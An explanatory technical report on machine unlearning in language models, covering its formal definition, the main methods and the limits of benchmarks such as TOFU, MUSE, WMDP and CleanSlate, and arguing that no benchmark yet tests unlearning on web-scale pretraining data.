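# Unlearning from web-scale training data: how far current methods reach and why no benchmark tests it

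## What unlearning is and what web scale adds

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it. The term dates from 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang described systems that could forget data, and anything derived from it, on request. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most early work responded to privacy rules such as the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Large language models have added more reasons for unlearning. Their developers now face copyright suits from authors and newspapers as well as privacy requests, and safety researchers have proposed using unlearning to remove knowledge about weapons.

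Almost all tests of unlearning use a few hundred to a few thousand examples that researchers prepared for the purpose. The models people want to correct learned from trillions of tokens of web text, and no public benchmark yet measures how well unlearning works on such data.

### Training and its data

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous corpus, mostly web pages. After each batch, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning briefly continues this process on a much smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

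Each document slightly shifts many of the model's parameters during training, and later documents shift the same ones again, so no document is stored in one particular place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an operator can find a record and delete it. In a model, nobody can cleanly locate what a single training example contributed. The dependable remedy is to remove the example from the corpus and train a new model, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

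### The formal definition

The standard definition of unlearning uses that expensive remedy as its yardstick. Let $D$ be the training corpus and $D_f \subseteq D$ the forget set, the documents that someone wants removed. The rest, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, is the retain set. If $A$ is the training procedure, then $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D_r)$ is the retrained reference, the model that the same procedure would have produced had the forget set never been in the corpus. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the finished model and the forget set and returns an edited model, which should behave like the reference:

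$$U(A(D), D_f) \approx A(D_r)$$

Training starts from random parameter values and processes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares distributions, meaning the models each procedure might produce and how likely each one is.

Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be equal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that identical answers to a list of prompts do not prove that the distributions are equal. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model.

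Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the distributions. The usual way of measuring the gap comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a computation. It uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and requires that for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same inequality hold with the edited and the retrained model swapped. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Other measures of distance are possible, including ones that compare the models' outputs and ignore their parameters. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept any of them so long as the comparison is with a model retrained without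 the forget set.

For language models, these guarantees remain mostly theoretical. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a family of algorithms with proven guarantees needs the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that table would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The methods that are practical to run have no known values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. "Approximate" describes the goal of such a method, and researchers still have to test whether the method achieves it.

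Under this definition, a perfectly unlearned model may still answer questions about the forget set, which a person requesting removal might not expect. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. Correct unlearning reproduces both results. It removes the effect of training on an example, which is the probability of the right output with the example in the corpus minus the probability without it. If thousands of web pages state a fact, removing one of them changes almost nothing, and an unlearned model should still state the fact.

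Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that a retrained model cannot be the standard for unlearning in language models, because full retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors cannot access proprietary corpora. They propose instead that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, also note that developers seldom release a full pretraining corpus, but they keep retraining as the most feasible standard.

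The practical complaint is fair, but the substitute changes the task, because without a reference nobody knows how much the model should still be able to say. A model that refuses every question about circles would look better than the correct result. Yoon and colleagues make this point about scores that measure the overlap between a model's answer and the original text. Refusing every question pushes the overlap towards zero, while a properly retrained model would often show more overlap than that.

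### Three aims behind one word

People who ask for unlearning may want any of three things, and a method that delivers one of them can fail completely at another.

Suppose a person uses the right to erasure to ask a company to delete her personal data. Researchers commonly read the European rule as covering the trained model as well as the stored records, although Bogen and colleagues say this is still debated. If the rule does cover the model, the aim is to remove the influence of her data, and success is defined by the retrained reference. If she objects that she never consented to the use of her data, the model's ability to guess things about her from other people's data may not matter.

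A safety team that wants a model to know nothing about making a toxic molecule is asking to remove knowledge rather than a specific list of documents. The team can collect some relevant texts, but these are only a sample of the relevant material in the corpus. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore define the target as a model trained without *all* the examples of the concept, including those the team never found. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list them all.

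A music publisher may only want a chatbot to stop printing a song's lyrics. An output filter could do this by comparing every reply with the lyrics and blocking any that match, without changing the model.

The terms for these aims are not settled. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of data influence and to call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they call the removal of data influence "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing the whole concept. This report uses "unlearning" in the older, data-based sense.

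Bogen and colleagues explain why success at one aim does not carry over to another. They name two goals, removing training data and suppressing outputs. They treat knowledge as latent information, meaning patterns that a model has learned from many documents and that may not appear in any single one.

When a developer suppresses an output, the information behind it may remain in the parameters and affect other outputs, so suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires the removal of training data. A filter that blocks a song's lyrics also has to recognise them, so the system must keep a copy of the lyrics or a second model trained on them. Yoon and colleagues describe a case in which the training data's influence is a skill. A developer has trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. The edited model fails on the problems from that collection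 but solves other hard problems as well as before. The skill should survive only if a model retrained without those solutions would also have it, which cannot be determined by testing the original problems alone.

Removing data does not reliably stop an output either. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data included photographs that people had taken at Disney parks and shared. Song lyrics pose the same problem, because deleting the publisher's page leaves copies on fan sites and in reviews that quote the chorus.

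A model can also work out knowledge after the documents that state it most directly are removed. High school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so a developer who removes only the papers on toxins may leave the model able to derive them. Removing all of chemistry would destroy far more knowledge than anyone asked to remove. Similarly, a model trained without a person's records may still infer her health from the records of similar people if a user includes her age and address in the prompt. Users can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it much as if no unlearning had taken place.

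Suppression can still be a good remedy. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the interested parties often care mainly about the output, and they expect that courts and regulators may accept reasonable efforts with imperfect results. A filter could serve the publisher in the example well. But a company that says it has removed the song from the model is making a different claim, which needs different evidence.

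### How the main methods act

Post-hoc unlearning means changing a finished model that was not trained with later removal in mind. Five such methods recur in the results below.

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that each step makes the forget text less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, pushes the same way but eases off on each example as its probability falls below what the original model gave it.
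- SimNPO, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the comparison with the original model and penalises the forget text's probability directly, adjusted for length.
- UNDIAL, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, subtracts a fixed amount from the model's score for each token to be forgotten and trains the model to match the probabilities that result.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, disturbs the intermediate values that the network computes in a few of its layers when it reads forget text.

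Engineers often combine such a method with ordinary training on retain data to limit damage to the rest of what the model has learned. At web scale, the retain set is nearly the whole corpus, so they have to use a small sample of it.

None of the five methods has the retrained reference as its target. According to Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent may at first bring the model closer to the reference, but then moves it past that point until the output turns to gibberish. NPO has a similar effect more slowly. UNDIAL has a fixed end point, but one that its designers constructed by hand. Yoon and colleagues accordingly class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation. This may understate what the methods can achieve, since a method with no guarantee might still bring the model close to the reference, but checking that requires a reference to compare with.

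### Four meanings of scale

A claim that an unlearning method scales can refer to the size of the corpus, the forget set or the model, or to the number of requests. Each can grow without the others, and each causes different problems.

Corpus size affects how expensive it is to retrain a reference model, how hard it is to find the right documents, and how strongly a model memorises a given text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted the same passages equally often in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens to train *Hubble*, a suite of open models for studying memorisation. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised the passages less. An unlearning method tuned on a small corpus may therefore have to remove stronger memorisation than it would with a large one.

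Compared with real requests, the usual tests can have forget sets that are much smaller in absolute terms but much larger as a share of the training data. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is between 1% and 10% of the data used to fine-tune the model. A news publisher with 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each would have a forget set of 100 million tokens. That is hundreds of times as much text as all of TOFU, but less than a thousandth of one percent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. For a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article, the case Maini and colleagues have in mind, the share would be about one part in 15 billion.

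Removal requests also keep coming. Thousands of people might each ask for removal, as Bogen and colleagues observe, and a developer who retrains could at best handle the requests in batches. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, with a possible extension to 90. Post-hoc methods are fast enough to meet that deadline, but each new request is applied to a model that earlier requests have already altered, so small errors can accumulate.

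Each step of unlearning takes more compute in a larger model, and there is also more to remove. Wei and colleagues found that models with 8 billion parameters memorised text after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion. Experiments have often used much smaller models than companies deploy. Dong and colleagues ran some of their comparisons on a model with 125 million parameters, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, more than 3,000 times as many.

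The table compares the amounts of text. The TOFU figure assumes roughly 100 tokens per question-answer pair, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

| Body of text | Size | Multiple of TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, all question-answer pairs | 4,000 pairs, about 400,000 tokens | 1 |
| Text planted in the Hubble corpus, counting repeats | 79.9 million tokens | 200 |
| Hubble's larger pretraining corpus | 500 billion tokens | 1.25 million |
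| Llama 3's pretraining corpus (2024) | about 15 trillion tokens | 37.5 million |

Hubble's corpus comes from an openly available, filtered collection of web pages, so outsiders can inspect the data its models were trained on. But the corpus is only a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's.

### What a web-scale benchmark would need

From here on, "web-scale unlearning benchmark" means a public test that meets four conditions. The sections below check existing work against them.

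1. The forget set consists of natural web text. Invented authors have a single source that the experimenter controls, whereas real facts and songs turn up in quotations, summaries and partial copies.
2. The pretraining corpus is known and open to search. Otherwise nobody can say which documents belong in $D_f$, or whether the same content remains in $D_r$.
3. The forget sets are of realistic size, both in absolute terms and as a share of the corpus.
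4. A retrained reference exists. Without $A(D_r)$, a tester cannot distinguish a model that has lost the influence of the data from one that merely keeps quiet about it.

TOFU supplies a retrained reference model, but only for a short fine-tuning stage on invented text. Hubble offers a known corpus of 500 billion tokens and pairs of models trained with and without certain passages, but those passages were planted in the corpus. The first and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together because the reference model depends on the forget set, so each new choice of natural documents to remove requires, in principle, another pretraining run.

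## How unlearning is tested today and why the forget sets are small

An unlearning benchmark provides a model, a forget set, test questions and scoring rules so researchers can compare methods on the same task. How far its results apply to web-scale data depends on where the model learned the target knowledge, how much text the forget set contains, and what testers compare the edited model with.

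*PreUnlearn* (2026), a paper on predicting the damage that unlearning does outside the forget set, divides benchmarks by when the model learned the material to be removed. In some, including TOFU, researchers teach a finished model new material in a short fine-tuning run and then try to remove part of it. In others, they try to remove something the model learned in pretraining. Researchers can repeat a short fine-tuning run without the forget set and compare the resulting model with the unlearned one. They can rarely repeat a pretraining run, so most tests on pretrained knowledge lack this comparison.

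### TOFU step by step

TOFU dates from January 2024, and nearly two years later *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still called it the "de facto testbed" for language models. To build it, Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They fixed each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance because a generic prompt had produced authors with nearly identical lives, most of them born in the 1970s, and book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers".

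The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs in five passes, which took 625 parameter updates at 32 pairs each. They measured the effect with ROUGE, which scores from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer's wording a reply reproduces in the same order. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs. It may also train on pairs about the other authors, but only about as many as it has to remove, because its compute must grow in proportion to the forget set. The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining 99%, 95% or 90% of the pairs.

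Testers check what the method damaged by questioning the edited model about the authors it should still know, real authors and general facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 400, 100 and 117 questions for these three sets. Three measures on each set give nine numbers, and their harmonic mean is the model's utility score. The harmonic mean falls towards zero if any one of the nine does, even if the others are high.

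To see what the method removed, testers compute a truth ratio for every question in the forget set. Let $q$ be the question, $c$ a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $w_1, \dots, w_5$ five wrong answers built on the same sentence pattern. With $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer $a$,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that length alone does not make an answer look improbable. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

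One TOFU question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The paraphrased correct answer names historical fiction, and one of the five wrong answers names romance. Suppose a model gives the paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.15. The wrong answers average 0.12, so the truth ratio is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2. A model that was never trained on text about this author might give the paraphrase 0.25 and the wrong answers 0.20 on average, for a ratio of 0.8. A low ratio means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and a ratio near 1 means it gives them about the same probability.

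The forget-quality score compares the edited model's truth ratios with those of the reference. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of forget questions on which the edited model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, uses the widest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

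The forget quality is the test's p-value. With $n$ questions for each model, Maini and colleagues' formula for it reduces to $2e^{-nD^2}$, capped at 1. A low value means that the test distinguishes the two models, so unlearning has failed. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

Suppose the gap is widest at a truth ratio of 0.5, and that 24 of the 40 questions in the smallest forget set fall below that point for the edited model and 16 for the reference. Then $D = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and the forget quality is $2e^{-1.6}$, or about 0.40, a clear pass. If the counts are 120 and 80 in the set of 200 questions, $D$ is still 0.2, but the forget quality is $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007, a clear failure.

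Forget quality therefore depends on the size of the forget set as well as on how well the data was removed. A model passes at the 0.05 level if the gap $D$ stays below about 0.30 with 40 questions or 0.10 with 400. With 100,000 questions, the limit would be 0.006. A pass on TOFU's smallest set is weak evidence of a match, and at web scale almost any difference would count as failure. A large benchmark would do better to report $D$ itself.

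The score does separate clear cases. Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data with one another, using authors that none of the models had seen, and got values between 0.77 and 0.99. A model trained on all the data scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ against the 90% reference. None of the four simple unlearning methods they tried scored above 0.05, even on the smallest forget set. On the larger sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

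However, a ruined model that produces gibberish can pass, because it may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, and its truth ratios can then match those of the reference. Maini and colleagues point this out and rely on the utility score to catch such models. Cho, Hwang and colleagues also found, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, that forget quality is highly sensitive to the choice of paraphrases, and they warn that the score may obscure whether a model has really forgotten.

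### The other standard benchmarks

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented authors. Half of the benchmark consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023. Meta had already released Llama-2-7B by then, so the model cannot have seen them. The other half uses the Harry Potter novels and a base model whose pretraining data did not include them. For each half, the researchers fine-tune one model on the forget and retain texts together and a reference model on the retain text alone.

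In MUSE, the model trained on everything scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the forget articles, and the reference model scored 33.1, so correct removal would roughly halve the score. Gradient ascent and NPO, used without retain data, pushed it far below that level, to 0, and the score on the retained articles also fell to 0. MUSE also tests larger forget sets, on which the models lost more of their utility, and several unlearning requests in a row.

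The WMDP benchmark, which Li and colleagues released with RMU in 2024, tests knowledge from pretraining. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, says the questions are accompanied by research papers from the PubMed database for biosecurity and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is used to check whether general knowledge survived. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, and a model trained without the biosecurity papers might well score above 25%, because it could work out some answers from ordinary biology.

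RWKU, also from 2024, names 200 famous people and provides 13,131 questions, but no documents to forget. Methods have to work from text that a language model generates about each person. They should lower accuracy on the person while preserving closely related facts, known as near neighbours. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the methods in the original RWKU tests did well on both. It suggests that the task may be impossible as posed, because nobody has established which neighbouring facts depend on the data to be removed.

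*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines invented and real text in one benchmark, which a public competition also used in 2025. Its forget set has 697 documents: 199 invented short stories, 203 invented biographies with fake phone numbers and social security numbers, and 295 real biographies from Wikipedia. The retain set has 690 similar documents. The stories are 150–200 words long and the real biographies 100–200, so these two parts of the forget set together hold fewer than 100,000 words.

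The real biographies in LUME come from Dolma, an open corpus that was part of the pretraining data for OLMo, the model family LUME uses. This brings LUME close to testing the unlearning of natural web text from a known corpus. But the researchers also fine-tuned OLMo on the biographies before the test, so the model was trained on them twice. A second model fine-tuned without the biographies would not be a clean reference, because its pretraining data would still include them.

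| Benchmark | Where the model learned the target | Forget set | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fine-tuning on invented authors | 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs | Model fine-tuned on the rest |
| MUSE, news | Fine-tuning on BBC articles | 0.8 million tokens | Model fine-tuned on the rest |
| MUSE, books | Fine-tuning on Harry Potter | 1.1 or 3.3 million tokens (the paper gives both) | Model fine-tuned on the rest |
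| LUME | Fine-tuning on stories and biographies | 697 short documents | Original text, MMLU and a privacy test |
| WMDP | Pretraining | Papers and code passages, with 3,668 test questions | 25% accuracy, the rate for guessing |
| RWKU | Pretraining | 200 names, with 13,131 test questions | Low accuracy on the person, stable accuracy on neighbours |

The MUSE paper describes its benchmark as a large-scale test, 22 times the size of TOFU. That figure compares the 3.3 million tokens in the Harry Potter set with 150,000 in TOFU. The forget set for the publisher with 100,000 articles would still be about 30 times as large as the Harry Potter set and 125 times as large as the standard news set.

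The forget sets are far too large a share of the training data. They make up a third of the fine-tuning text in MUSE's news test and half of the documents in LUME. This makes the retain data unrealistically helpful, because a method can train on much of what the model learned in fine-tuning and should keep. At web scale, no practical sample could cover that much of what the model should keep.

For some time, results on these benchmarks were hard to compare with one another. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had implemented UNDIAL on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP, that RMU had been introduced only for WMDP, and that NPO was formulated differently on TOFU than on MUSE. Its software combines the three benchmarks, nine unlearning methods and 16 measures. The team also released more than 450 checkpoints, or saved models, so that others can test new measures on the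 same models.

Dorna and colleagues used the framework to test the measures themselves. They trained 30 models with TOFU's forget information and 30 without it, and checked how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. It did much worse when they briefly trained unlearned models on the forget set again. The scores often returned faster than in a model that had never seen the data, which suggests that models had passed on the truth ratio while still holding some of the knowledge.

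They then compared eight methods, with 27 tuning attempts each. The overall score combined memorisation, utility and privacy, where privacy means that an outsider cannot tell whether the forget set was in the training data. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52, while the reference itself scored 0.58. Gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on retain data to gradient ascent, came last because it suppressed the forget text far below the level of the reference, which reveals that the model was trained on that text. In their survey of September 2026, Xu and colleagues note that leaving privacy out of the score reverses the ranking in favour of gradient difference. A shared framework makes such disagreements visible, but the forget sets are no larger than before. The comparison used 400 TOFU questions and a model with 1 billion parameters.

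Research in 2026 still relies on this material. *TULIP* uses TOFU, WMDP and a third test whose forget set is 20 question-answer pairs about one sales contract. Of the 15 benchmarks in the survey by Xu and colleagues, several newer ones vary something other than the size of the forget set. In DUSK, documents in the forget set share knowledge with documents outside it. PCH uses a stream of requests that affect one another, and ORT expresses the same target in different ways.

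### What small fine-tuned sets buy

This design makes sense mainly because the reference model takes little compute to train. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two workstation graphics cards, and each TOFU reference takes about as many updates as the original fine-tuning, at most 625. Researchers can therefore train a separate reference for every forget set and repeat the experiment with other models. Dorna and colleagues could not have built their 60 test models if each had needed its own pretraining run.

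Fine-tuning also guarantees that the model has learned what it must forget. In LUME, the models reproduced the documents perfectly before unlearning began. Without such a check, a method could appear to remove something the model had never learned. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, tests knowledge from pretraining, so it had to use celebrities whom the model already recognised well.

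If the text to be forgotten is invented, the model cannot have learned the same information from another source. Ramakrishna and colleagues object that the Harry Potter test in MUSE lacks this safeguard. The base model had not been trained on the novels, but much of their content also appears on Wikipedia and social media. If the model still knows a character's name after unlearning, testers cannot tell whether unlearning failed or the name came from somewhere else.

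Small forget sets also suit the case of a private person with a single Wikipedia article, and Maini and colleagues expect most requests under the right to be forgotten to concern such rare documents. Twenty question-answer pairs represent the article's content fairly well, but not its share of the corpus. They represent a publisher's archive poorly in both respects.

Preparing the test material also takes work. In LUME, two of the researchers reviewed every story, and three language models checked the generated questions, discarding any that they could not answer from the document. Such checks are feasible for 1,387 documents, but for a forget set of 100,000 articles, testers would have to review only a sample or rely on automatic checks.

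### How results change when the test changes

A few benchmarks dominate the field. Thaker and colleagues examined 72 papers from 2024 in a public reading list on unlearning. Of these, 82% used one set of questions about things to forget and another about things to retain. Almost half used at least one of the top five benchmarks, and these papers received about 80% of all citations in the sample. TOFU or WMDP was used in 31% of the papers. A weakness in one of these benchmarks therefore affects much of what researchers believe about unlearning methods.

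Thaker and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by making harmless changes to the questions. On TOFU, they joined two questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. In one example, a reference model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly, as it should. A model trained to reply "I don't know" about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. ECO, a method that classifies each prompt as forget or retain and garbles the forget prompts, left this one intact and answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author. But over many such pairs, both methods usually erred by refusing the whole prompt. Pairing the questions hardly affected gradient ascent, although its answers were worse to begin with.

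For WMDP, they altered the general-knowledge questions by replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19, which appears often in the forget material. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse. The method had apparently taught the model to answer badly whenever the forget vocabulary appeared, whatever the question was about.

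Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can look good on TOFU without changing the model. Every question-answer pair concerns one author, and nearly all give the author's full name. A filter that searches for the names of forgotten authors and replaces the reply with an apology caught every forget question in the two smaller sets and 99.7% in the largest, with no false alarms. They acknowledge that a fixed apology does not match what a retrained model would say, so the filter does well only on accuracy and does not meet TOFU's own standard.

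ECO's classifier used an even simpler shortcut on WMDP. The testing software puts the topic on a line above each question, and the general-knowledge topics often include the word "college", while the hazardous ones do not. With that line, the classifier separated the two sets perfectly. Without it, accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than a coin toss.

These failures occur because the questions divide neatly into two kinds, which could also happen in a benchmark with a billion tokens. But small prepared datasets make this division easy to produce and exploit. A forget set of natural web text would not divide so neatly, because a news article may mention dozens of people, some of whom also appear in articles by other publishers.

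The size of a forget set can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), Pal and colleagues found that NPO and RMU worked nearly as well with small subsets of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets as with the full sets, even with randomly chosen documents. A coreset is a subset that can replace the full set with similar results. Keywords from the forget set accounted for much of the effect.

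If a method can generalise from a few documents to the rest, a large removal may need less computing than its size suggests. But these forget sets cover narrow subjects, such as biosecurity or a single series of novels, whose documents share a vocabulary. The archive of a general newspaper has no such shared vocabulary, so a method might generalise poorly from a sample of its articles to the others. The keyword explanation also fits what happened with "SARS-CoV-2", since a method that reacts to a few distinctive words will remove a narrow subject quickly but also damage harmless text that uses the same words. Success with the million tokens of Harry Potter may therefore show that a method can suppress a few hundred names and terms, which is a much smaller task than removing the influence of a million tokens of varied text.

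### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

Results on TOFU, MUSE and LUME can predict results on web data only if unlearning affects knowledge from a short fine-tuning run the same way it affects knowledge from pretraining. Maini and colleagues list TOFU's restriction to fine-tuned knowledge as a limitation, which they say they accepted so they could control what the model had seen.

Unlearning an invented author is likely to differ from unlearning a real person. The invented author appears in only a few question-answer pairs at the end of training, and none of the model's other knowledge depends on them, whereas a real public figure appears in many documents throughout pretraining, connected with places, events and other people. The most direct comparison is *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which used two models that handle images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.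 The researchers matched real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning to both kinds. Performance on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

The result concerns recognising pictures and may not hold to the same degree for text. The real faces and landmarks may have been harder to remove because the models learned them at an earlier stage of training, or because they were famous and so probably appeared many times in the training data. The comparison does not separate these explanations. An obscure Wikipedia article might be as easy to unlearn as a TOFU author if repetition is the cause, but it would still be hard to unlearn if the cause is the stage of training.

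DUAL, a benchmark by Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), addresses this question for text. Xu and colleagues write in their survey that it takes facts from Wikidata, a public database of simple statements that each link two things, and distinguishes facts a model learned in pretraining from those it learned in fine-tuning. It also accounts for how prominent each fact is, so researchers can compare an obscure pretrained fact with an obscure fine-tuned one. But DUAL tests single facts, whereas a publisher's request concerns whole documents and everything the model learned from them.

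Until there is similar evidence for documents, a good TOFU score is best treated as a minimum requirement. A method that cannot remove 20 invented authors without ruining the model is unlikely to work on a publisher's archive. Even a method that scores well may have been tuned for knowledge that is easy to remove, and the same settings could leave pretrained knowledge largely in place.

Benchmarks based on fine-tuning also skip the step of finding the data to forget. Maini and colleagues divide a real removal into finding that data and then removing its effect, and TOFU tests only the second step because it gives the method the exact forget set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that most work on unlearning methods likewise assumes the given forget set fully captures what is to be deleted. This is true by design in a synthetic benchmark, since the designers put the information into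 the model themselves. Someone who asks for a song or a name to be removed from a model trained on the web supplies no forget set, so the developer has to work out which of billions of documents the model learned it from.

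## From a removal request to the documents behind it

A removal request usually names a work, a person or a topic, but post-hoc methods compute their updates from specific strings of text. Someone has to choose those strings before unlearning can start.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call this step forget set curation. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, tests it on 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 annual charts of 1970 to 2025 and on 50 books, most of them from the free online library Project Gutenberg. A request names 50 works. A curator, which can be any procedure for choosing text, searches a corpus and returns a forget set. An unlearning method then edits the model, and testers measure how much it can still reproduce of the 50 works and of all the others.

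The aim is to stop the model from reciting the lyrics while preserving its ability to describe what the song is about. CleanSlate therefore includes 12,088 questions about the content of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (in the cupboard under the stairs).

### Measuring whether a model can recite a passage

CleanSlate moves a window of 200 characters along each work, ten characters at a time. The first 100 characters are the prefix $x$, which the model receives as a prompt, and the next 100 are the suffix $z$. The probability that the model continues with exactly this suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

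$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

A window is extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, meaning the model would print the suffix word for word on average at least once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose a suffix has 25 tokens, about 100 characters of English. The model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 22 tokens and 0.2 to each of the other three. The product is $0.95^{22} \times 0.2^3$, or about 0.0026, so the window is extractable. If one more token's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.0005 and the window no longer counts. CleanSlate's main score is the percentage reduction in extractable windows, so a method scores the same for pushing a window just below the threshold as for making a near-certain recitation impossible.

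Models can recite only small parts of most works. The researchers chose each model's 50 works from those in which at least 5% of the windows were extractable. Even among these works, Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 599 of 8,513 windows. Choruses are often extractable when verses are not, and different models recite different passages of the same song.

Some windows are extractable even though the model was not trained on the song. The Weeknd's "Drive" came out in 2025, after Llama-3.1-8B was trained, yet the model assigns a high probability to parts of its chorus. The chorus repeats itself so closely that the prefix already contains most of the suffix, and removing training data could not prevent this.

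### The corpus footprint of a song

Jha and colleagues traced how far the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" have spread beyond lyrics pages. They appear in a Python file on GitHub, a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob, a Stack Overflow answer that uses them as filler text, a restaurant review that works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich, and a site that recasts them as pickup lines. An output's corpus footprint is all the passages that can support it.

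The researchers estimate the size of a work's footprint by looking for exact matches between the work and a corpus. An $n$-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Coverage at $n$-grams is the share of the work's words that lie inside a matching run of at least $n$ words. If a song has 200 words and 150 of them lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the corpus, its coverage at 5-grams is 75%.

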